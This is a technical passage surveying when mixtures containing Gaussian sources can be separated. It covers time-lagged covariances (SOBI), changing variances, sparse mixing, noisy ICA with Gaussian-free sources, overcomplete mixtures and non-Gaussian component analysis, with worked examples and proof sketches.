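AMUSE can isolate the first series at lag one but leaves a rotation between the other two. At lag two, it separates all three. In practice the right lag is unknown, so Belouchrani and colleagues developed SOBI (1997), which uses several lags at once. No single rotation makes all the estimated lagged covariance matrices exactly diagonal, so SOBI looks for the rotation that makes them as nearly diagonal as possible by maximising the sum of their squared diagonal entries. This also minimises the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, because a rotation does not change the total.

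SOBI can separate any number of Gaussian sources, as long as every pair has different autocorrelations at one or more of the chosen lags. Virta and Nordhausen (2018) proved in *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* that if some sources match at all of these lags, SOBI can separate them from the other sources but not from each other. White noise has no autocorrelation at any lag, so all the white-noise sources fall into one such group. Virta and Nordhausen also give a test for the size of this group, which adds up the squared lagged covariances of the outputs that should be noise and checks whether the total is too large to be due to chance.

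Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Vector Analysis*, state exactly when no method of this kind can separate two sources. This happens if and only if both sources are Gaussian and their temporal covariance matrices are proportional. A source's temporal covariance matrix contains the covariances between its values at every pair of times.

To see why, scale both sources so that proportional matrices become equal, and rotate the pair by an angle θ. The new outputs are cos θ·s₁ + sin θ·s₂ and −sin θ·s₁ + cos θ·s₂. The covariances between one output and the other, over all pairs of times, form the matrix

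sin θ cos θ (R₂ − R₁)

If R₁ = R₂, this is zero for every angle. The outputs are then independent, because they are jointly Gaussian, and they have the same time structure as the original sources. If the matrices differ, the outputs are correlated at some pair of times unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only changes order and sign. When the data points are independent draws from one distribution, every R is a multiple of the identity, so no two Gaussian sources can be separated, which is why the classical rule allows at most one Gaussian source.

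If a mixture also has non-Gaussian sources, the condition matters only for pairs of Gaussian ones. In the four-source example, we can subtract the Laplace and uniform contributions at each time step, then diagonalise the lagged covariance of what remains in the Gaussian plane. The method needs data with a meaningful order, such as recordings or a language model's activations along a text, and shuffling the data first would destroy the information it uses.

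### Variances that change

Gaussian sources without autocorrelation can still be separable if their variances change over time. The matrix R is then diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the source's variance at each time. Two sources have proportional matrices only if their variances rise and fall in the same proportion.

*Separation Is a Riesz Energy* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies data from several environments, which could be segments of one recording or separate datasets. The mixing matrix is the same in every environment, but the source variances change. The paper calls the list of a source's variances, one per environment, its signature.

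Suppose one source has variance 1.5 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, while the other has 0.5 and then 1.5. We pool equal amounts of data from the two environments and whiten them, and the source directions then lie at 45 degrees to the axes. The pooled covariance is the identity, so it can't determine the rotation. But the covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) in the first environment, and (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) in the second. Both matrices have eigenvectors at 45 degrees, so either one gives the source directions.

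If both sources have variance 1.5 and then 0.5, the covariances are 1.5I and 0.5I, which are the same in every direction. The pooled data are not Gaussian, because each source mixes a wide Gaussian with a narrow one, but their excess kurtosis is 0.75 in every direction of the plane, so the rotation remains. The classical theorem does not apply to the pooled data because the shared changes in variance make the two sources dependent.

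With finite samples, signatures that differ only slightly are hard to use. Bi and colleagues measure the difference between sources i and j over K environments by

Sᵢⱼ = (1/K) Σₖ (pᵢ(k) − pⱼ(k))² / (pᵢ(k)pⱼ(k))

where pᵢ(k) is the variance of source i in environment k. This is the Fisher information about a rotation between the two sources, meaning how strongly each sample responds to a small turn. Let Eⱼ be the sum of 1/Sᵢⱼ over all the other sources i. With n samples and a fixed number of sources, the best methods have an error of about Eⱼ/n, where the error is the squared sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. For variances of 1.5 and 0.5, S is 4/3, and 1,000 samples give a typical error of about 1.6 degrees. For variances of 1.05 and 0.95, S is only 0.01, and the same number of samples gives about 18 degrees.

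The number of environments matters more as the number of sources d grows. Since the average variance of each source is 1, a signature over two environments amounts to a single number. The signatures of a hundred sources then all lie in one short interval, so many are nearly indistinguishable. Even when signatures are spread as evenly as possible, E grows as d² for two environments, as d log d for three, and as d for any fixed number of four or more. Bi and colleagues prove that no method can recover the directions accurately with a sample much smaller than E. Ignoring constants, 100 sources therefore require a sample at least on the order of 10,000 with two environments and 100 with four. The sample sizes they prove sufficient are larger.

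Extra environments help only if they change the variances in new ways. Eight environments whose signatures all lie along one line need roughly as many samples as two environments. These numbers are relevant to brain imaging, where researchers often estimate 100 to 300 components. On real brain scans, E helped predict which components would differ most between two halves of the data, but the formula underestimated how much they would differ.

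When the variance drifts continuously, one can divide the recording into blocks and treat each block as an environment. *Large-Sample Properties of Non-Stationary Source Separation for Gaussian Signals* (Bachoc, Muehlmann and colleagues, 2022) proves that jointly diagonalising the covariances of the blocks recovers the mixing matrix as the sample grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem requires the variances of the sources to follow sufficiently different paths and limits how far the dependence within a source can extend in time.

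Economists also use changing variances, for example when shocks are larger in some periods than in others. If the relative variances of some shocks are the same in every regime, the model is only partly identifiable. *Structural Gaussian mixture vector autoregressive model with application to the asymmetric effects* (2020) shows that additional restrictions can then identify the shocks of interest, and that shocks with matching variances need stronger restrictions.

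### Several datasets with different mixing

Separate datasets can have different mixing matrices. For example, brain scans of several people may contain related sources that combine differently in each person. Anderson and colleagues study this case under the name independent vector analysis. The sources within each dataset are independent, but each may depend on its counterpart in the other datasets.

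Suppose two datasets each mix two Gaussian sources. After whitening, the first dataset is Q₁ times its sources and the second is Q₂ times its own. The covariance matrix between the datasets is then Q₁DQ₂ᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D holds the correlation of each source with its counterpart. If these correlations are 0.9 and 0.1, the singular value decomposition of the covariance matrix gives Q₁ and Q₂, up to order and sign. This method is canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling developed before ICA existed.

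If both correlations are 0.5, the covariance between the datasets is 0.5Q₁Q₂ᵀ. This determines how the sources of one dataset line up with those of the other, but rotating both sets of sources by the same angle leaves it unchanged. Correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 leave the same ambiguity, because flipping the sign of one source in one dataset makes them equal. Differences in variance do not help, because each dataset has its own mixing matrix that can absorb any change of scale. If two Gaussian sources in one dataset do not depend on any sources in the other datasets, those datasets provide no information about the rotation between the two.

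### Sparse mixing matrices

Another approach assumes that the mixing matrix is sparse, with many zero entries, because each source affects only some of the observed variables. Rotating the Gaussian sources leaves the covariance unchanged but usually fills in the zeros. In the 45-degree example, diag(2, 1) has two non-zero entries and the rotated matrix has four, so we choose diag(2, 1) if we look for the sparsest matrix that gives the right covariance.

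Sparsity is an assumption about A and, unlike time structure or changing variances, adds no new measurements. If the turned matrix is the true one, the search still returns diag(2, 1), and no amount of data can reveal the mistake. The assumption also depends on the choice of observed variables, because whitening or rotating the data usually destroys the zeros. Sparse methods therefore work with the original covariance.

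Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, give conditions under which the sparsest matrix is the true one, up to the order and signs of its columns:

- For any two sources, the sets of variables that they affect differ in at least two variables.
- Reordering the rows and columns of A can make it lower triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal.
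- The covariance has no special pattern that comes from an accidental cancellation between entries of A. This holds for almost all values of the non-zero entries.

The search is also limited to matrices that meet the second condition. The turned matrix violates the first condition, since both of its sources affect both variables. It also violates the third, because the zero covariance between x₁ and x₂ comes from a cancellation.

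Ng and colleagues prove that the first condition is necessary if one uses only the covariance and sparsity. For example, let A have columns (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that the two sources affect sets of variables that differ only in x₁. The covariance has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The matrix with columns (1/√2, 0) and (1/√2, √2) gives the same covariance and also has three non-zero entries, so sparsity does not distinguish the two matrices.

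The same ambiguity arises in causal discovery, which tries to infer causes from observational data. The first matrix means that x₁ influences x₂, and the second that x₂ influences x₁. If all the noise is Gaussian, the two fit the data equally well. Ng and colleagues show that sparse ICA and a standard form of causal discovery are the same mathematical problem, except that one uses the covariance matrix and the other uses its inverse. The first two conditions hold exactly when the corresponding causal graph is the only one that implies its set of conditional independences.

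To find the matrix, Ng and colleagues minimise a penalty that favours zeros, together with terms that enforce the sample covariance and the triangular structure. They tested the method on simulated mixtures of ten sources that satisfied the conditions. With 1,000 samples, its accuracy stayed fairly stable as the share of Gaussian sources rose from none to all, while FastICA, a popular algorithm that relies on non-Gaussianity, became less accurate. The optimisation can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so they ran it several times and selected among the results. They give no theory of how many samples the method needs.

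*Sparse Gaussian ICA* (Abrahamsen and Rigollet, 2018) gives such a theory, but for random mixing matrices. Each entry of A is non-zero with a small probability θ, and the non-zero entries are independent Gaussian draws. There may be more sources than observed variables. The result requires θ to be at most of order 1/√s, where s is the number of sources, so that two variables rarely share more than one source. It also requires θ to be large enough for each source to affect a reasonable number of variables.

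Their algorithm recovers one column at a time from the covariance matrix C:

1. Pick two variables with non-zero covariance. They must share a source, and usually they share exactly one.
2. For each other variable k, compute the ratio C₂ₖ/C₁ₖ of its covariances with the two chosen variables. If the shared source has column a and is the only source linking k to them, the ratio is a₂a_k/(a₁a_k) = a₂/a₁, which is the same for every such k. The most common ratio therefore picks out a set of variables that the source affects.
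3. For every variable i, take the median of Cᵢₖ/C₁ₖ over the variables k in this set. Overlaps with other sources affect only a minority of these ratios, so the median is aᵢ/a₁.
4. Use C₁₂ = a₁a₂ to find the scale of the column. Then subtract aaᵀ from C and start again, until only diagonal entries remain.

For example, suppose a source has entries 2, 1, 3 and −1 on four variables, and no other source links any two of them. The first variable has covariances 6 and −2 with the third and fourth, and the second variable has 3 and −1. The second variable's covariances are half the first's, so a₂ = a₁/2. The covariance between the first two variables is 2, so a₁² = 4, which gives the first entry up to sign.

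If the two chosen variables share more than one source, the algorithm can return a wrong column. Abrahamsen and Rigollet therefore keep a column only if subtracting it makes the relevant part of the covariance sparser. With a sample covariance, the algorithm groups ratios that are approximately equal. It needs about s² samples when θ is near its upper limit, and fewer when the matrix is sparser. For example, when θ is s^(−2/3), slightly more than s^(2/3) samples are enough as s grows. The sources only have to be uncorrelated, and the method tolerates separate noise on each variable because such noise affects only the diagonal of C.

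If θ is much larger than 1/√s, most pairs of variables share several sources, and the ratios no longer identify a single column. The covariance matrix of r variables still contains r(r+1)/2 separate numbers, which could be enough to determine the non-zero entries of the mixing matrix. Abrahamsen and Rigollet suspect that the covariance may identify much denser matrices, even those with a constant fraction of non-zero entries. They left open which weaker conditions on the mixing matrix would make this possible.

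## Sources that are partly Gaussian, and mixtures with added noise

A source can be non-Gaussian and still contain some Gaussian noise. If the recordings also contain Gaussian noise, their distribution doesn't determine how much of the Gaussian variance belongs to the source and how much to the noise. Moving variance between the two changes the source's distribution but not the direction of its column, unlike the rotation of Gaussian sources in the previous section, which changes the directions of their columns.

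### One variable with many descriptions

Let r be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let g be an independent standard Gaussian, and suppose we observe x = r + g. The density of x is an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −1 and 1, which merge into a single flat-topped peak. We can describe x as one non-Gaussian source without noise, or as a two-valued source with Gaussian noise of variance 1. We can also assign 0.3 of the Gaussian variance to the source and leave 0.7 in the noise. All three descriptions give x the same characteristic function, cos(t)·exp(−t²/2), so no amount of data can distinguish them.

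The same thing happens in a mixture with added Gaussian noise e, as Voss, Belkin and Rademacher (2015) explain in *A Pseudo-Euclidean Iteration for Optimal Recovery in Noisy ICA*:

A(s + h) + e = As + (Ah + e)

Here h is a vector of independent Gaussian variables, one for each source. It is part of the sources on the left and part of the noise on the right.

The variance of a source is therefore not identifiable, and setting it to 1 no longer fixes the length of the column. In the example, x has variance 2. The column has length √2 if we treat all of x as the source, but length 1 if we treat only the random sign as the source.

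### Splitting off the Gaussian noise

Forré resolves the ambiguity by moving as much Gaussian variance as possible into the noise. He calls a random variable Gaussian-free if it cannot be written as the sum of another variable and independent, non-constant Gaussian noise. The older name for this property is "no Gaussian component". The random sign r and the sum r + g are both non-Gaussian, but only r is Gaussian-free.

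His splitting theorem states that every real-valued random variable y, even one without finite moments, has the same distribution as f + n, where f is Gaussian-free and n is Gaussian, independent of f, with some variance σ² (possibly zero). This σ² is the largest Gaussian variance that can be split off y. The decomposition is unique, except that a constant can move between f and n.

The proof uses characteristic functions. Splitting off a Gaussian of variance v means dividing φ(t), the characteristic function of y, by exp(−vt²/2). The split is possible exactly when the quotient φ(t)·exp(vt²/2) is itself a characteristic function. Characteristic functions never exceed 1 in absolute value, so

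|φ(t)| ≤ exp(−vt²/2)

for every t. If v could be arbitrarily large, φ(t) would be zero everywhere except at t = 0, where it is 1. This is impossible because characteristic functions are continuous, so the possible values of v have an upper limit σ². A theorem of Paul Lévy about limits of characteristic functions shows that σ² itself is also possible.

The part left after removing this much noise is Gaussian-free, since otherwise we could remove more than the maximum. Removing less would leave some Gaussian noise behind, so the decomposition is unique. For r + g, the quotient is cos(t)·exp((v − 1)t²/2), which is unbounded when v > 1. Therefore σ² = 1, and the Gaussian-free part is the random sign.

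### Which distributions are Gaussian-free

Two simple tests cover most of the distributions used in ICA.

- **Range:** Adding Gaussian noise to a variable gives every interval of the real line a positive probability. Any variable that never falls in some interval is therefore Gaussian-free. This covers every bounded variable, such as a uniform variable or a coin flip, and one-sided variables such as exponential and Poisson ones.
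- **Decay of the characteristic function:** By the inequality above, a variable that contains Gaussian noise has a characteristic function that shrinks at least as fast as that of the noise. The Laplace characteristic function, 1/(1 + t²/2) for variance 1, shrinks much more slowly, so the Laplace distribution is Gaussian-free. So are the heavy-tailed Student t distributions, whose characteristic functions decay only exponentially.

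A Gaussian-free variable can look very Gaussian. The equal mixture of 100 Laplace sources from earlier has the characteristic function (1 + t²/200)⁻¹⁰⁰, which eventually shrinks more slowly than that of any Gaussian, so the mixture is Gaussian-free. A standard Gaussian cut off at six standard deviations is Gaussian-free because it is bounded, yet a full Gaussian exceeds that limit only about once in 500 million draws. Any distribution can be cut off far enough out that the change is similarly small, so no finite sample can rule out that a source is Gaussian-free.

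Forré points out that the assumption does not restrict which data we can model, because we can move the Gaussian part of a source into the noise and keep the rest as the source. But the model we recover may then differ from the process that produced the data, because we have counted any Gaussian fluctuations in the real signals as noise.

### Identification under correlated noise

Suppose x = As + e, where the sources are independent and non-constant, and e is Gaussian noise independent of them with covariance matrix Σ. The noise may be correlated across the observed variables, and it may be absent in some directions. Forré proves that if the columns of A are linearly independent and every source is Gaussian-free, the data distribution determines:

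- the columns of A, up to order and scale;
- the distribution of each source, up to the same order and scale and an added constant;
- the full noise covariance Σ.

The splitting theorem helps explain why. We already know that any two descriptions have the same columns, up to order and scale. Because these columns are linearly independent, some projection of the data contains only one source plus Gaussian noise. Both descriptions apply to this projection, and its Gaussian-free part is unique, so the source has the same distribution in both. Near t = 0, dividing the characteristic function of x by that of As gives the characteristic function of the noise, which determines Σ.

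If only one description has Gaussian-free sources, the two can disagree in a limited way. Let A₁ and Σ₁ belong to the Gaussian-free description, and let Σ₂ be the noise covariance in the other one. Then

Σ₁ = A₁ΔA₁ᵀ + Σ₂

where Δ is a diagonal matrix whose entries δⱼ ≥ 0 are the amounts of Gaussian variance that the other description assigns to the sources. Written out, Σ₁ − Σ₂ = δ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + δₖaₖaₖᵀ, so variance can move only along the columns of the sources.

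For example, suppose the sources are two random signs with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the noise covariance has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Moving variance from the noise into the sources lowers the diagonal entries but leaves the 0.8 unchanged, since no source affects both variables. The correlation also limits how much variance we can move. If we assign none to the second source, we can assign at most 0.36 to the first, because with more, Σ₂ would not be a valid covariance matrix. Without the Gaussian-free assumption, the noise covariance is thus only partly identifiable, as Davies (2004) had already shown in *Identifiability issues in noisy ICA*.

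The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian. *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (2020) allows noise with an unknown distribution, but it requires the noise on different observed variables to be independent and imposes some further conditions.

### Reading a source through noise

Even if we know the distribution of a source, we may not be able to recover its values. If x = r + g, the best guess for r is the sign of x, which is wrong about 16% of the time even if we know the model exactly.

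We can still ask which reading direction recovers a source best. Voss and colleagues measure this by the variance that the source contributes to u·x, divided by the variance of everything else in u·x. For a source with column a, the best direction is

u = C⁻¹a

where C is the covariance of the data. To see this, scale u so that u·a = 1. The source's contribution is then fixed, so the best u is the one that minimises the total variance uᵀCu. The minimum depends only on C and the direction of a, both of which are identifiable. The best reading direction is therefore the same however we divide the Gaussian variance between the source and the noise, although the value of the ratio changes.

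In the example with correlated noise, C has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 2), and the best direction for the first source is proportional to (1, −0.4). Subtracting part of x₂ adds some of the second source but removes a larger amount of the shared noise. If we count only the random sign as the source, the ratio is about 1.47, compared with 1 for x₁ alone.

Added noise also interferes with whitening. The covariance of the data includes the noise, so whitening does not generally make the columns perpendicular. In the example, it leaves them about 114 degrees apart, so an algorithm that looks for a rotation cannot match both columns.

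Voss and colleagues avoid this problem by using fourth cumulants. The fourth cumulant of a mean-zero variable y is E[y⁴] − 3E[y²]², which is the excess kurtosis times the squared variance. Adding independent Gaussian noise does not change it. For example, r and r + g both have a fourth cumulant of −2, but the excess kurtosis is −2 for r and −0.5 for r + g.

Their algorithm builds a matrix M = ADAᵀ from the fourth cumulants, where D is diagonal, and uses M in place of the covariance. The columns of A are perpendicular in the sense that aᵢᵀM⁻¹aⱼ = 0 when i ≠ j. Starting from a random combination of columns, each step cubes the coefficient of every column, multiplies it by a constant and rescales the result. One column soon dominates, and the algorithm then searches for the next. The method requires every source to have a non-zero fourth cumulant.

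On simulated mixtures of 14 sources in 14 dimensions, the algorithm recovered the sources better than FastICA and other standard methods when it had enough samples. Those methods' estimates of the mixing matrix's columns stay biased under Gaussian noise even with unlimited data. With few samples, the algorithm did worse because fourth cumulants are hard to estimate accurately.

### More sources than dimensions

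When there are more sources than observed variables, two Gaussian sources always prevent us from identifying the whole mixing matrix, because in any number of dimensions we can rotate the two sources without changing the distribution of the observed variables.

With exactly one Gaussian source there is nothing to rotate. In the square case its column is identifiable, but with more sources than dimensions it may not be, because Gaussian variance can move between sources. Wang and Seigal give an example with two observed variables:

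x₁ = w₁ + g₁ + g₂  and  x₂ = w₂ + 2g₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are exponential variables, g₁ and g₂ are standard Gaussians, and all four are independent. We can describe the data with three sources in two ways:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Source with column (1, 0) | w₁ | w₁ + g₁ |
| Source with column (0, 1) | w₂ − g₁ + g₂ | w₂ |
| Gaussian source | g₁ + g₂ | g₂ |
| Column of the Gaussian source | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

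The sources in each description are independent. In the first, they are independent because g₁ + g₂ and g₂ − g₁ are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated. Both descriptions have one Gaussian source, but its column points in a different direction in each.

Wang and Seigal prove exactly when this can happen. Suppose no two columns of A are proportional. They call A identifiable if its columns can be recovered, up to order and scale, for every choice of independent, non-constant sources with at most one Gaussian among them. This holds if and only if no combination

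λ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + λₖaₖaₖᵀ

equals bbᵀ for a non-zero vector b that is not proportional to any column of A. The λⱼ may be negative.

The condition comes from comparing covariances. Two descriptions must agree on the non-Gaussian columns, but their sources may differ by some Gaussian variance. If the Gaussian columns are a and b, then bbᵀ equals aaᵀ plus a combination of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ for the non-Gaussian columns, with one coefficient for each transfer of variance. In the example,

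(1, 2)(1, 2)ᵀ = 2(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ − (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + 2(0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

treating each pair as a column vector. Going from the first description to the second, the source with column (1, 0) gains variance 1 and the source with column (0, 1) loses variance 2.

The example depends on sources that are partly Gaussian. If we require Gaussian-free sources, w₁ and w₂ are the only non-Gaussian ones, and the noise (g₁ + g₂, 2g₂) has a covariance with rows (2, 2) and (2, 4). This covariance is identifiable by Forré's theorem, and it has rank 2, so a single Gaussian source cannot produce it. If the noise came from one Gaussian source with column b, its covariance would be bbᵀ, which determines b up to sign. A matrix that fails Wang and Seigal's condition can therefore still be identifiable if we also assume that the non-Gaussian sources are Gaussian-free and their columns are linearly independent.

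Checking the condition for a particular matrix means solving a system of quadratic equations, and no fast general method is known. For almost all matrices, however, identifiability depends largely on the numbers of sources and observed variables. With p observed variables, almost every mixing matrix is identifiable if there are at most p(p − 1)/2 sources (45 when p = 10), and almost none is if there are more than p(p − 1)/2 + 1.

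At exactly p(p − 1)/2 + 1 sources, the equations typically have 2^(p−1) complex solutions, counted up to scale. Non-real solutions come in pairs, so for p ≥ 2 the number of real solutions is even. With four variables and seven sources, seven of the eight solutions are the columns of the mixing matrix, so the eighth is also real and the matrix is not identifiable. With three variables and four sources, the columns are the only four solutions, so the matrix is identifiable.

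Wang and Seigal also give an algorithm for mixtures with one Gaussian source. It finds the non-Gaussian columns from fourth cumulants, then searches the covariance for the remaining column. They applied it to 49-pixel patches of photographs, using a model with 114 sources. The Gaussian columns estimated separately from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the estimate is stable, but this agreement does not test whether the source is exactly Gaussian.

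An identifiable mixture can still take an impractical amount of data to estimate. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers non-Gaussian sources mixed into two dimensions, where the columns of the mixing matrix have equal length and are spaced at equal angles. Everything is known except a common rotation of the columns. With ten sources, each with excess kurtosis 4, the columns are 18 degrees apart, and estimating the rotation to within 4.5 degrees with 75% probability takes at least 60 million observations.

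The data in this example are visibly non-Gaussian, but their excess kurtosis is 0.6 in every direction, so it contains no information about the rotation. The equal spacing cancels all the simpler angular patterns in the density, and the remaining patterns weaken exponentially as the number of sources grows.

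## Non-Gaussian component analysis: locating a subspace without independent sources

The results so far assume that the non-Gaussian sources are independent of one another, but many real signals are not. For example, two people in a conversation take turns, so one voice is usually quiet while the other is loud. Non-Gaussian component analysis (NGCA) allows any dependence among the non-Gaussian signals, as long as the rest of the data is Gaussian and independent of them. However, it recovers only the subspace that contains the signals, not the directions of individual signals within it.

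*Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Blanchard, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method, and a longer paper, *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Blanchard, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2006), followed. Earlier methods looked for projections that score highly on a chosen measure of interest, such as kurtosis. Blanchard and colleagues instead define Gaussian noise as uninteresting and keep everything else. The noise can be as large as the signals, so discarding directions of low variance would not remove it.

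Non-Gaussian component analysis assumes that the non-Gaussian part of the data is the part that matters, but a Gaussian source may carry the information a researcher wants. Blanchard and colleagues also warn against using the method on discrete variables, because these look strongly non-Gaussian whether or not they are interesting.

### Two forms of the model

The first form of the model adds noise to a signal:

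x = s + n

The signal s varies only within an m-dimensional subspace E of the p-dimensional data space, and its coordinates may depend on each other in any way. The noise n is Gaussian with covariance Γ, is independent of s, and can point in any direction, including directions inside E.

The second form describes the density of the data:

p(x) = g(Tx)·N_Γ(x)

Here N_Γ is the density of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Γ, T is an m × p matrix, and g is an unknown function. The density of the data is therefore a Gaussian density multiplied by a factor that depends on only m projections of the data.

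A small example has both forms. Let x₁ = r + n₁ and x₂ = n₂, where r is a random sign and the noise is standard Gaussian. The density of x₁ is the average of two bell curves centred at −1 and 1, which equals the standard Gaussian density times e^(−1/2)cosh(x₁). Since x₂ is an independent standard Gaussian,

p(x₁, x₂) = e^(−1/2)cosh(x₁)·N_I(x₁, x₂)

So T selects x₁, and g(t) = e^(−1/2)cosh(t).

The general argument follows the same steps. Multiplying the data by Γ^(−1/2) makes the noise standard Gaussian and moves E to a new subspace. We then split the noise into two independent parts, one inside this subspace and one perpendicular to it. The signal plus the inside part has a density in m dimensions, and we define g as the ratio of that density to the m-dimensional standard Gaussian density. Multiplying the signal-plus-noise density by the density of the perpendicular part gives the density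 of the transformed data. This equals the p-dimensional standard Gaussian density times g, which depends only on the projection onto the subspace.

The steps also work in reverse. If the density has the second form, we can choose coordinates in which m of them have an arbitrary joint density and the other p − m are independent standard Gaussians. This is slightly more general than adding noise in every direction, which always blurs the signal. The second form also covers a noiseless uniform signal, with g equal to zero outside an interval. Panov (2010), in *Estimation of the Signal Subspace Without Estimation of the Inverse Covariance Matrix*, writes the model as a linear mixture, which makes it easier to compare with ICA:

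x = A₁y + A₂z

where y contains the m signals, z contains the p − m Gaussian sources, and y and z are independent.

### Why only the subspace can be recovered

The data distribution does not determine T, g or Γ. If we double T and replace g(t) by g(t/2), the density stays the same. In the example, we can also give the Gaussian factor variance 2 along x₁, as long as we adjust g to compensate. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the kernel of T, the set of vectors v with Tv = 0, is nevertheless identifiable. Moving a data point along these vectors changes only the Gaussian factor. (This is true only if m is as small as possible, a condition they leave implicit.)

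Within the signals, there is a further freedom. For any invertible matrix M,

A₁y = (A₁M)(M⁻¹y)

ICA requires the entries of M⁻¹y to be independent, which rules out most choices of M. NGCA does not require this, so every M gives a valid description.

Unlike rotated Gaussian sources, non-Gaussian signals usually have different distributions along different axes, and their joint distribution within the subspace is identifiable. But NGCA makes no assumption that would favour one set of axes over another.

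Before whitening, the columns of the signals again differ from their reading directions. Suppose the noise in the example has covariance rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The signal r still has the column (1, 0). But the projection that separates it from the independent noise is

x₁ − 0.8x₂ = r + (n₁ − 0.8n₂)

The noise left in this projection is uncorrelated with n₂ and therefore independent of x₂, so the reading direction is (1, −0.8). Blanchard and colleagues call the span of the reading directions the "non-Gaussian subspace", while Panov calls the span of the columns the "signal subspace". Panov shows that multiplying the first subspace by the data covariance C gives the second. In this example, C has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and C(1, −0.8) = (1.36, 0), which points along the column. The two subspaces coincide after whitening, so we assume white data from here on.

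### When the subspace is unique

Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011), in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction*, proved exactly when the data distribution determines the non-Gaussian subspace. Theis and Kawanabe had presented the main idea at a 2006 conference in *Uniqueness of non-gaussian subspace analysis*.

The theorem uses the smallest m for which the data have a description x = A₁y + A₂z. Theis and colleagues call this number the essential dimension. It is zero only if the data are entirely Gaussian, and it is p for p independent Laplace sources. For data with finite variances and a description with m < p, the following three statements are equivalent:

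- The number m is the essential dimension.
- No change of basis among the signals y gives a coordinate that is both Gaussian and independent of all the others.
- Every other description with the same m has the same non-Gaussian subspace and the same Gaussian subspace.

The theorem excludes m = p because the non-Gaussian subspace is then the whole space, which is unique even if it contains Gaussian sources.

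The four-source mixture shows how uniqueness fails when m is too large. Its essential dimension is 2, and the non-Gaussian subspace is the plane spanned by the Laplace and uniform columns, a₁ and a₂. If we set m = 3, we can move s₃ into y, since y may have any distribution, and leave s₄ as the only Gaussian source. We could instead move s₄, or any combination cos θ·s₃ + sin θ·s₄. Each angle gives a three-dimensional subspace spanned by a₁, a₂ and cos θ·a₃ + sin θ·a₄, and all of these subspaces fit the data distribution equally well.

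All these subspaces contain the plane of a₁ and a₂. In general, we can split off the extra Gaussian coordinates one at a time until none remain, and by the theorem this always ends at the same minimal subspace. Setting m too high therefore adds Gaussian directions but loses no signals. If m is too low, no exact description exists. Estimating m from samples is a separate problem.

Assuming a large Gaussian part is also stronger than assuming that the data look Gaussian in most directions. Diederichs, Nemirovski and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse Non Gaussian Component Analysis by Semidefinite Programming*, motivate NGCA by noting that high-dimensional data tend to look Gaussian in almost any randomly chosen direction. But a whitened mixture of 100 independent Laplace sources also looks nearly Gaussian in most directions, and it has no Gaussian part, so its essential dimension is 100.

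### Outline of the proof

For independent sources, the classical ICA theorem relies mainly on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Ghurye and Olkin extended Darmois–Skitovich to independent vectors, but *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) explains that their version is not enough to extend the ICA theorem in the same way. To establish that a vector is Gaussian, their version requires the matrices that multiply it to be invertible, so it does not cover vectors that are only partly mixed.

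Theis and colleagues instead use a differential equation. A variable with characteristic function φ is Gaussian with variance c if and only if

φφ″ − (φ′)² + cφ² = 0

Dividing by φ² gives (log φ)″ = −c, so log φ is quadratic. The undivided form is defined even where φ is zero and log φ is undefined. For a Gaussian vector, the matrix of second derivatives of log φ is also constant and equals minus the covariance matrix.

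Now take two descriptions of the same white data, with signals y and y′ and Gaussian sources z and z′. Assume that no independent Gaussian coordinate can be split off from either y or y′. The two descriptions are related by

y′ = B₁y + B₂z  and  z′ = B₃y + B₄z

The subspaces agree if B₂ and B₃ are both zero. The proof has three steps.

1. B₁ is invertible. Otherwise some combination of the coordinates of y′ would contain none of y, so it would be Gaussian. Because the data are white, this combination is uncorrelated with all perpendicular combinations of y′. Their Gaussian terms are therefore independent of it, and so are their signal terms, since y is independent of z. We could then split it off from y′, which contradicts the assumption.

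2. Since y′ and z′ are independent, their joint characteristic function is a product of one factor for each. The mixed second derivatives of its logarithm are therefore zero. In terms of y and z, this means B₁H(u)B₃ᵀ = B₂B₄ᵀ, where H(u) is the matrix of second derivatives of the logarithm of y's characteristic function at u. The right-hand side does not depend on u because z is Gaussian.

3. Since B₁ is invertible, H(u)B₃ᵀ is also constant. If B₃ were not zero, B₃ᵀ would have a non-zero column v, and H(u)v would be the same for every u. At u = 0 it equals −v, because y has identity covariance. Rotate y so that v points along the first coordinate. Integrating then gives log φ = −u₁²/2 plus a function of the other coordinates. The first coordinate of y would therefore be Gaussian and independent of the rest, which again contradicts the assumption.

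Thus B₃ is zero, so B₄ must be invertible. The equation in the second step then reduces to B₂B₄ᵀ = 0, so B₂ is zero too.

### A Gaussian projection is not enough

When the sources are independent, a projection is exactly Gaussian only if it contains no non-Gaussian source. This test fails for dependent signals. For example, if Z is a standard Gaussian variable, the two coordinates of (Z, Z² − 1) are uncorrelated, since their covariance is E[Z³ − Z] = 0, and the first is exactly Gaussian. But the first coordinate determines the second, so the data points all lie on a parabola.

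We cannot split Z off as an independent Gaussian. No other direction in the plane is Gaussian, because any linear combination that includes Z² is bounded on one side, which a non-constant Gaussian cannot be. The essential dimension of the pair is therefore 2, and Z belongs to the non-Gaussian subspace.

Now add an independent standard Gaussian W and scale the second coordinate to variance 1:

x = (Z, (Z² − 1)/√2, W)

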